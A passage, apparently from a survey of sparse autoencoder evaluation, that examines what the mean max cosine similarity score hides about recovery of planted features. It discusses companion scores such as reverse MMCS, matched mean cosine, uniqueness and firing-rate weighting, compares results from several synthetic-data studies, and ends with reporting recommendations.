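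Those SAEs still contained directions that differed between runs. Tajfar and Tajfar measured the distance from each direction to its closest counterpart in the other dictionary and took the largest distance across both dictionaries. It was between 1.19 and 1.21, out of a maximum of 1.41, so in every pair of runs at least one direction was more than 70 degrees from every direction in the other dictionary. A two-sided worst-case distance therefore overcorrects, because a single unmatched latent can raise it almost to its maximum.

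Training can also remove the surplus. Pali and Schnass developed an algorithm that deletes directions that are rarely used or nearly identical to others, and separately adds promising new ones. On synthetic data, it recovered the planted dictionary from random starting dictionaries of various sizes, without being given the true number of directions or how many were active per signal. When such a method works, few spurious directions remain, so the forward and reverse scores should be nearly equal.

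## What can one average hide about recovery?

Dictionaries with the same MMCS can recover the planted features very differently. Suppose dictionary A contains half of the planted features exactly, and the other half have best-match cosines of 0.3, roughly the chance level for a few thousand latents in 128 dimensions. Its MMCS is (1 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.65. Dictionary B has the same MMCS if every feature has a best-match cosine of 0.65, which puts the nearest latent 49 degrees away from each feature.

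A researcher could study half of the features through A's latents but none of them properly through B's, because only 42% of the squared length of each feature's closest latent in B lies along that feature.

The mean does limit how many features can pass a given threshold. Let S be the MMCS and p the share of features with a best-match cosine of at least t. Features that pass contribute at most 1 each to the mean, and the rest contribute less than t. So S is at most p + (1 − p)t, which gives

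p ≥ (S − t) / (1 − t)

If every best-match cosine is at least some floor L, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of (S − L) / (t − L). For a threshold of 0.9 and a floor of 0.3, the limits are as follows.

| MMCS | Smallest possible share at 0.9 or above | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0% | 58% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.90 | almost 0% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 100% |

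Only an MMCS very close to 1 guarantees that most features have a close match. The share of features with a close match is most uncertain when the MMCS is about equal to the threshold for a close match, since that share can then be almost anything.

### The area under the recovery curve

Counts and means are both computed from the same n best-match cosines, and a simple identity connects them. Let cᵢ be the absolute value of the best-match cosine for planted feature i, so that it lies between 0 and 1. The recovery curve R(t) is the share of features with cᵢ ≥ t. It starts at 1 when t = 0 and falls as t rises.

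Feature i counts as recovered at every threshold from 0 up to cᵢ and at none above it. It therefore adds 1/n to the height of the curve over a stretch of length cᵢ, which is an area of cᵢ/n. Adding up these areas for all features gives

∫₀¹ R(t) dt = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ = MMCS

Tajfar and Tajfar prove this identity and note that it is an instance of the standard layer-cake representation. Dictionary A's curve stays at 1 up to a threshold of 0.3, then at 0.5 up to a threshold of 1, so its area is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Dictionary B's curve stays at 1 up to a threshold of 0.65 and then drops to 0, so its area is also 0.65. B recovers more features at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.65, and A recovers more above 0.65.

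With signed cosines, the identity still holds if every best-match cosine is zero or positive. This is nearly always true of dictionaries with hundreds of varied latents. A negative best-match cosine would subtract its absolute value from the total.

The identity shows that MMCS weights every threshold equally, including those no researcher would choose. With 1,024 latents in 100 dimensions, the chance level by absolute cosine is about 0.34, so thresholds up to about 0.3 add nearly 0.3 to the score even if the SAE has learned nothing. Many papers use a threshold between 0.9 and 1, but that whole range can add at most 0.1.

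### Three training runs with nearly equal scores

The same paper compares the two kinds of summary on trained SAEs. Tajfar and Tajfar used the same 384 planted features as for their untrained dictionary and made each data point from three of them, picked at random. They trained three SAEs with 1,024 latents each, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting directions and the training data. They again counted features at a threshold of 0.927, or 22 degrees, which is a third of the smallest angle between any two planted features.

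| Training steps | Share at 0.8 or above | Share at 0.9 or above | Share at 0.927 or above | MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99–100% | 84–85% | 66–69% | 0.9325–0.9348 |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 64–69% | 22–33% | 0.9013–0.9067 |

After 10,000 steps, the MMCS values of the three runs differed by at most 0.0054. But 55% of the features (213 of 384) passed the threshold of 0.927 in one run and failed it in another. Between any two runs, 134 to 151 features switched between passing and failing. The total number recovered differed by only 12 to 43, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

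If each run had recovered as many features as it did but picked them at random, about 59% of features would have changed status. The actual figure is only slightly lower, so knowing which features one run recovered would hardly help predict which ones another would recover. This makes sense for data in which every feature is equally common and none is much easier to find than the rest.

The choice of threshold also affects how many features could switch between recovered and missed from one run to the other. In the first run, 39% of all features had a best-match cosine between 0.9 and 0.927, so a small decrease could put many of them below a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, no more than 7% of features can have switched, because each run missed only 2 or 3%.

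Tajfar and Tajfar prove that the MMCS scores of two dictionaries differ by at most the worst-case distance between the dictionaries, while a count can jump when a cosine crosses the threshold. That distance was about 1.2 in these runs, so the theorem allows changes far larger than 0.0054. The stability more likely comes from averaging. If each feature's cosine moved independently by about 0.04 from one run to the next, the mean of 384 cosines would move by only about 0.002.

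This stability makes MMCS useful for comparing training methods, since a small difference in score is less likely to be due to the seed or the threshold. But stability in the average doesn't support claims about a particular feature. Showing that an SAE reliably finds feature 17, for example, would require that feature's best-match cosine in each run.

MMCS can also make a real change look minor. Between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, each run lost 158 to 186 features at the 0.927 threshold and gained 13 to 21, but the MMCS fell only from about 0.93 to 0.90. Latents that matched a typical feature at one checkpoint were 21 or 22 degrees from their nearest counterparts at the other, so the dictionary had changed considerably.

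The fall is easier to see in 1 − MMCS, the distance from a perfect score, which grew by about half in the first run, from 0.065 to 0.098. The count at 0.927 exaggerates the decline because many features were close to that threshold, while the count at 0.8 barely changed.

### Common and rare features

The features in the runs above were all equally common. In language models, some features are far rarer than others, and an average over all of them can hide a drop in recovery that occurs almost entirely among the rare ones.

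Korznikov and colleagues tested this with their 3,200 planted features in 100 dimensions. They argue that earlier toy experiments, with about two features per dimension, made recovery too easy. In their own data, each feature fired independently, and its coefficient came from a log-normal distribution. They trained four types of SAE, aiming for 20 active latents per input to match the data. Besides TopK and BatchTopK, they used JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own firing threshold, and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

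In the first version of the data, every feature fired on one point in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and the other three types recovered almost none. Rarity cannot explain those three failures, since no feature was rarer than any other.

In the second version, firing rates ranged from about one point in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The average number of active features stayed at about 20. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7 and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka found slightly more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most common ones.

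Unequal firing rates therefore hurt TopK badly but slightly helped the other three types, which at least found the features that fired most. The fall from 99.9% to 43% is the clearest evidence of how much rarity hurts recovery, because the number of features, the average number active and the SAE stayed the same.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the loss to the reconstruction objective, which favours common features. That preference could be strong. With these firing rates, the most common 43% of features account for 98.6% of all firings, so an SAE that ignored the other 57% would lose very little of the data.

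### Weighting by firing rate

MMCS gives each planted feature a weight of 1/n, so one that fires once in 316,000 points counts as much as one that fires once in 16. The alternative is to weight each best-match cosine by its feature's firing rate pᵢ:

weighted MMCS = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

The next table shows both scores for the data with unequal rates, assuming that an SAE matches the most common features exactly and the rest only at the chance level of 0.35. The 8% and 43% rows are therefore idealised versions of the two results above, not measured scores.

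| Features recovered | Share of all firings | MMCS | Weighted MMCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Most common 8% | 55% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Most common 43% | 99% | 0.63 | 0.99 |

The dictionary in the last row is close to dictionary A from the start of this section. Its MMCS of 0.63 looks mediocre, but its weighted score of 0.99 looks almost perfect, even though it lacks 57% of the features.

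Equal weighting suits a researcher who wants to know whether a method can find every feature. On a real model, the feature they want may seldom fire, and a score dominated by common features would not show whether the method could find it. Equal weighting also suits a dictionary meant to be an inventory of what the network represents.

Weighting features by firing rate is appropriate for measuring how well the dictionary describes a typical input. Sulam and colleagues' argument connecting MMCS to reconstruction error assumes that all features are equally active. If firing rates differ, each feature's error counts in proportion to how often it fires, so the weighted score replaces the plain one in the argument. If coefficients also differ in typical size, the weight should be the firing rate times the mean squared coefficient. A weighted score of 0.99 means that the best choice of latents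 leaves at most about 2% of the variance unexplained.

A trained SAE may fall far short of that. In the experiment, TopK explained only about 71% of the variance, presumably because a one-layer encoder often cannot identify which 20 of 3,200 overlapping features are active. The weighted score describes the directions available for reconstruction, not how well the encoder uses them.

Equal weighting is also a problem when some features hardly appear in the training data. If an SAE were trained on only 100,000 points with these firing rates, about 12% of the features would fire less than once on average. No method could learn a feature that never fired, but MMCS would still include it. Researchers should report how often each feature appeared during training, or at least how many never did.

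### MMCS on a benchmark with correlated features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four types on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark with correlated features, and this time reported MMCS. Here k is the number of active latents per input.

| SAE type | MMCS at k = 20 | MMCS at k = 100 | Explained variance at k = 20 | Explained variance at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
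| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

TopK again did best, and every type scored higher with 100 active latents than with 20. The scores can also differ between models that explain similar amounts of variance. TopK with k = 20 and BatchTopK with k = 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but their MMCS values were 0.644 and 0.489.

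All eight scores are well above chance, which is about 0.13 in the benchmark's 768 dimensions. But different kinds of recovery can produce the same average. After correction for chance, TopK's 0.644 becomes 0.59. That could mean 59% of the directions had an exact match and the rest were at chance, or that every direction was about 50 degrees from its closest match. The second case would be much worse for interpreting individual latents.

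The highest score, 0.825, is hard to interpret because the paper does not state how wide these SAEs were or whether the average runs over features or latents. With the recommended 4,096 latents for the benchmark's 16,384 features, an average over planted features could be at most 0.50 if the features were at right angles, as derived earlier. The benchmark's features overlap slightly, which raises this limit, but not to anywhere near 0.825. So either the SAEs were much wider than recommended or the average ran over latents, as in the reverse MMCS. In the second case, 0.825 would mean that the latents matched features fairly well, but it would leave out the thousands of features that no latent matched. The comparison between SAE types is still useful if the widths were the same.

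### Similar medians, different recovery

A median is also a single number, but it hides different things than a mean does. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports medians for 200 SAEs, trained from 20 random starting points in each of ten settings. The data had 256 planted features in 64 dimensions. None of the SAEs achieved full recovery, which the paper defined as every feature having its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. Of the 51,200 possible matches (256 features in each of 200 SAEs), 215 succeeded, or 0.42%.

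The medians ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, compared with 0.34 for 256 random directions and 0.37 for 512. With 256 latents, 95% of random best matches would lie between about 0.27 and 0.45, so in every setting the typical feature had a match that random directions would rarely produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recovery, the highest median is only 0.59, so training had moved the latents towards the planted features without bringing most of them close.

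This happened even though the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly. They did so with far too many latents active. On a typical input, the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of planted features that were active.

The table covers the six settings in which half of the features belonged to parent–child pairs, where the child can fire only when its parent does. The last two columns are averages over the 20 SAEs in each setting.

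| Latents | Sparsity penalty | Median best-match cosine | Features at 0.90 or above | Features matched at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.472 | 2.2 | 0.0% |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.512 | 9.6 | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.572 | 15.4 | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.727 | 23.1 | 0.5% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.712 | 34.3 | 3.6% |

With 256 latents, penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar medians, 0.572 and 0.584, but the lower penalty produced about 15 close matches per SAE and the higher one produced none. The median was also slightly higher for the best setting with 256 latents than for the best with 512, although the wider SAEs had 50% more close matches and about seven times as many at a threshold of 0.95.

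The median is the threshold at which the recovery curve falls to one half. It depends on nothing else about the curve, so it is the same whether the better half of the features have cosines of 0.75 or 0.99. The mean would be higher in the second case, but lower cosines among the worse half could cancel the difference.

Doubling the number of updates in the setting with the highest median raised that median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training the same SAEs on small random batches, as is usual in practice, gave a slightly higher median of 0.739 but fewer very close matches: about one feature above 0.95 for every four SAEs, instead of about one per SAE. The paper then trained 20 SAEs this way for each of the 165 combinations of settings and again found no full recovery. A third of these 3,300 SAEs had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but the other 2,200 had enough.

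Rare features may account for part of the result. Each parent fired on one point in 32 and each child on one in 1,024. At the strongest penalty, the median fell from 0.584 when a quarter of the features were children to 0.473 when half were. The children's rarity could have caused this drop, but so could their dependence on their parents, and the paper notes that its design cannot separate the two. Separate medians for the children and the other features would at least show whether only the children's scores fell.

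### The histogram of best-match cosines

Computing MMCS already produces the list of n numbers behind every summary in this section. Plotting that list as a histogram needs no new measurements and would resolve most of the ambiguities above. The histogram for dictionary A would have two peaks, at 0.3 and 1, and the one for dictionary B would have a single peak at 0.65. For the runs by Tajfar and Tajfar, a histogram would show how many features lay just below 0.927. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* includes such a histogram for its setting with 512 latents, pooled over 20 SAEs.

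The plot is more useful if it also shows the distribution for a random dictionary of the same size, on the same axes. If a peak coincides with that distribution, the SAE has probably missed the features in that peak, wherever it falls on the scale.

The second is a split by firing rate, which the experimenter knows because they chose it. The unequal rates that Korznikov and colleagues used can be conveniently grouped by factors of ten. The last column is again for a hypothetical SAE that exactly matches the most common 43% of features and leaves the others at chance.

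| Firing rate | Share of features | Share of all firings | Mean best-match cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 19% | 84% | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 23% | 14% | 1.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1.4% | 0.38 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 0.2% | 0.35 |

Four group means are enough here to show that the SAE finds features with firing rates down to about 1 in 1,000 and almost none below that. Readers can weight these means by each group's share of features to get the MMCS of 0.63, or by its share of firings to get the weighted score of 0.99. If there are too few features to fill a histogram for each group, a scatter plot of best-match cosine against firing rate works better.

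The same approach works for any other property the experimenter controls. For example, in data with parent–child pairs, the experimenter could split the features into parents and children, provided that some of each are equally common.

A histogram does not always show what causes a peak. Features clustered near 0.71 could share a merged latent, or each could have its own latent with a large error. Checking whether each feature's closest latent has a similar cosine with a second planted feature can distinguish these cases.

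## Which companion scores expose what it misses?

Like MMCS, a histogram of best-match cosines uses only the largest entry in each row of the table of cosines. Reverse MMCS (which averages over latents instead of features), matched mean cosine and feature uniqueness use more of that table.

### Two scores from SynthSAEBench

Matched mean cosine pairs features and latents one to one. If P is the set of pairs with the largest total absolute cosine, the score is

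matched mean cosine = (1 / min(M, n)) Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈P |cos(fᵢ, aⱼ)|

The smaller of the two sets runs out first, so P contains min(M, n) pairs and the score is their plain mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took this score from *Position* and reported uniqueness alongside it. Let i*(j) be the planted feature with the largest absolute cosine with latent j. Then

uniqueness = (number of different features among i*(1), …, i*(M)) / M

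Uniqueness is 1 when no two latents have the same closest feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench because earlier toy experiments were small and nearly every paper built its own. The standard version has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. Their directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them slightly apart. Firing rates follow a power law, from 40% of inputs to 0.05%, and an average input has 34 active features. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. Each parent has four children, and only one can fire at a time, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. A child also fires more strongly when its parent does. Weak random correlations link features across the whole set.

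Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at the recommended width of 4,096. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest matched mean cosine and detected features best, even though they explained relatively little of the variance. Their F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the known firings. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever part of the input remains, explained the most variance but did poorly on both matched mean cosine and F1. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, Matching Pursuit explained even more variance while its matched mean cosine fell.

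Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka last of four types using MMCS on the same benchmark. The score may partly explain this, since MMCS favours mixtures when latents are scarce and one-to-one pairing does not. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave their Matryoshka SAEs a purpose-built method for reviving dead latents, and the widths may have differed, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of the score.

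### Five small dictionaries

Suppose an experimenter plants four orthogonal features in a space with more than four dimensions. Spurious latents are orthogonal to all four features, so their cosine with each is 0. A merged latent lies halfway between two features and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The last column divides the matched total by max(M, n) instead of min(M, n).

| Dictionary | M | MMCS | Reverse MMCS | Matched mean cosine | Uniqueness | Matched total / max(M, n) |
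|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four features | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each feature twice | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The four features and four spurious latents | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One feature four times | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two merged and two spurious latents | 4 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.35 |

Matched mean cosine corrects the merged dictionary's inflated MMCS. Each merged latent can pair with only one of its two features, so the other two features pair with spurious latents at a cosine of 0. The cosines therefore sum to 1.41 instead of 2.83, and their mean is 0.35.

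Reverse MMCS falls when the dictionary contains spurious latents but not when it contains exact duplicates. Uniqueness is 0.5 in both cases, but low uniqueness with a high reverse MMCS indicates duplicates rather than spurious latents.

The uniqueness of the merged dictionary depends on how the code breaks ties. Each merged latent is equally close to two features, and each spurious latent is equally close to all four. Always picking the first tied feature gives 0.5, but other tie-breaking rules can give values up to 1. Ties have no effect on the dictionary with four features and four spurious latents, because the exact latents already account for every feature.

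Exact ties are rare in real data, but they point to a wider problem with uniqueness, which is that even a spurious latent has a closest feature. If all n features are equally likely to be closest to a random direction, a random dictionary's expected uniqueness is approximately

(n / M) (1 − e^(−M/n))

With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, this is 0.88, so an untrained dictionary would have high uniqueness on SynthSAEBench. Its matched mean cosine would be only about 0.15, roughly the largest absolute cosine between a random direction and any of the features. Uniqueness is therefore informative only when the cosines are well above chance.

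### Pairing cures merging but not padding

One-to-one pairing does not penalise surplus latents. They are left unpaired and add nothing to the total, and when M exceeds n, the divisor min(M, n) stays at n. The dictionary with four spurious latents therefore keeps its score of 1, and would keep it with any number of them. Adding a latent to a dictionary that is already at least as wide as the planted set can only leave the score unchanged or raise it, as with MMCS.

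Adding a spurious latent lowers the matched mean cosine only while the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Suppose there are 100 features at right angles to each other, and a dictionary has 50 latents that each match a different feature exactly. Its matched mean cosine is 1. Adding 50 spurious latents at right angles to every feature lowers the score to 0.5, but adding another thousand doesn't change it.

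The score of 1 before any padding also shows that the divisor can hide missing features. In an extreme example, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested other evaluation methods on SynthSAEBench with a "perfect oracle" whose decoder directions were the first 4,096 planted features. Its matched mean cosine is 1 by construction, although three quarters of the features are missing. The score is reasonable for judging whether a narrow SAE has learned clean directions, and every SAE in the comparison had the same width. But it would mislead a reader who read it as the share of all features recovered.

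Because of this divisor, unmatched vectors in the larger set do not lower the score. When M is at least n, matched mean cosine is a stricter form of MMCS with absolute cosines and can never exceed it. When M is at most n, matched mean cosine has the same relation to reverse MMCS.

In *Position*, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 planted features had a matched mean cosine of 0.95 with those features but only 0.77 with one another. With 80 latents for 800 features, the two scores were 0.75 and 0.60. The paper attributes the gap at 160 latents to selection ambiguity, where several latents can match one feature well and different runs end up with different sets.

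The gap also arises partly because the two scores average over different numbers of latents. The comparison with the truth averages over the best 80 pairs and drops the other 80 latents, while a comparison between two SAEs of equal width leaves no surplus, so all 160 latents count. Either duplicate or spurious latents could produce these numbers. Reverse MMCS would help distinguish them, because it would stay near 0.95 if the surplus latents also matched features closely and fall well below that if they did not.

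Dividing by max(M, n) penalizes both kinds of mismatch. In the table, it lowers the score from 1 to 0.5 for both the duplicated and the padded dictionary. The wide SAEs in *Position* would score 0.48 instead of 0.95, the narrow ones 0.075 instead of 0.75, and Chanin's oracle 0.25 instead of 1. The resulting score cannot exceed MMCS or reverse MMCS, provided all three use absolute cosines.

But this divisor caps the score at the ratio of the smaller set to the larger. An SAE at SynthSAEBench's recommended width could not score above 0.25, however good its latents were. The score also doesn't show whether features are missing or latents are surplus. A better solution is to divide the same matched total by n and by M separately and report both results. Dividing by n gives a matched form of recall, and dividing by M gives a matched form of precision. The padded dictionary has a recall of 1 and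 a precision of 0.5, while Chanin's oracle has a recall of 0.25 and a precision of 1.

Counts of recovered features miss what MMCS misses. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a test with 128 planted features in 42 dimensions and an SAE with 8,192 latents. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents active, but 24.2% when it kept 30. Group Bias Adaptation, a training method from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025), recovered all of them when its target firing rates covered the right range, and 3.9% when they did not.

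The differences in recall are large, but ties aside, at least 8,064 of the 8,192 latents had no effect on any of the percentages. Matched mean cosine would also leave out 8,064 latents. Uniqueness would be of little use at this width because it could not exceed 128/8,192, or 1.6%, even for a dictionary of perfect copies. Reverse MMCS would be the most useful addition.

Bal calls the share of features recovered "recovery precision", which can confuse readers because that share is recall. With about 15 of its 128 latents active, an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty scored 0.15, barely above the chance level of about one in nine.

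### Choices in 2025 and 2026

*Position* gives the clearest reasons for one-to-one pairing. It argues that two dictionaries should count as equivalent if their directions differ only in order and scale, which pairing by absolute cosine can test. Its score comes from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, where it is called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

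Even with optimal pairing, scores need to be compared with chance. In the same paper, with 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 and SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty scored 0.63. By a rough estimate, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 after optimal pairing, so a score of 0.63 indicates almost no recovery.

MCC has two meanings in this literature. In independent component analysis it usually compares activations, by correlating each latent's activity with each true coefficient across inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way and reports the cosine between matched directions separately, because a low activation score could come from wrong directions or from an encoder that activates the wrong latents. On data with 100 features, the directions of the paper's TopK SAE had a mean cosine of 0.93 with the true directions,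 but only 49% of the latents it activated corresponded to features that were active.

The activation version also depends on the smaller set. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested it on artificial encoders of known quality. An encoder that kept only one factor out of ten still scored 1. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. The noise score grows roughly as √(2 ln M / N) for N samples. This is the rough chance formula for MMCS with samples in place of dimensions, because a correlation over N samples is a cosine between two vectors of length N. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random encoder's score next to the real encoder's.

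Other papers report several scores. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports MCC, F1 for all features and for rare ones, and coverage, the share of features matched above a cosine of 0.8. It also breaks recovery down by firing rate, using 16,384 latents for 16,384 features, so dividing by min(M, n) or max(M, n) gives the same result. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* defined a separate test for merging before running its experiments. None of its 200 SAEs contained an active latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, so its mediocre cosines did not come from latents that cleanly combined two features.

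For language models, which have no planted features to compare against, researchers have moved towards agreement between training runs as the companion score. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of *Position*, that researchers should report this agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity, because otherwise they have to start interpreting latents again with each new SAE. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average agreement of about 0.80, but agreement depended strongly on how often latents fired. Matched latents that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most active group.

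### What to report with MMCS

All three companion scores come from the table of cosines that MMCS already requires, although one-to-one pairing takes extra computation. A paper that reports MMCS on planted features should include at least the following:

- Both directions of MMCS, as separate numbers. If the forward score is mediocre, matched mean cosine can help show whether features share latents.
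- The chance level of every score, from a random dictionary of the same size run through the same code. If the SAE started from data points, its score before training belongs here too.
- The width M, together with n, d and the number of latents that ever fire.
- The sign convention, signed or absolute.
- A histogram of the best-match cosines, and preferably a second one for the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) plots the second kind for two SAEs trained on GPT-2, with the smaller dictionary in place of the planted features. Many of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents had a close counterpart in the smaller one, but 657 did not, which a mean alone would not have shown.
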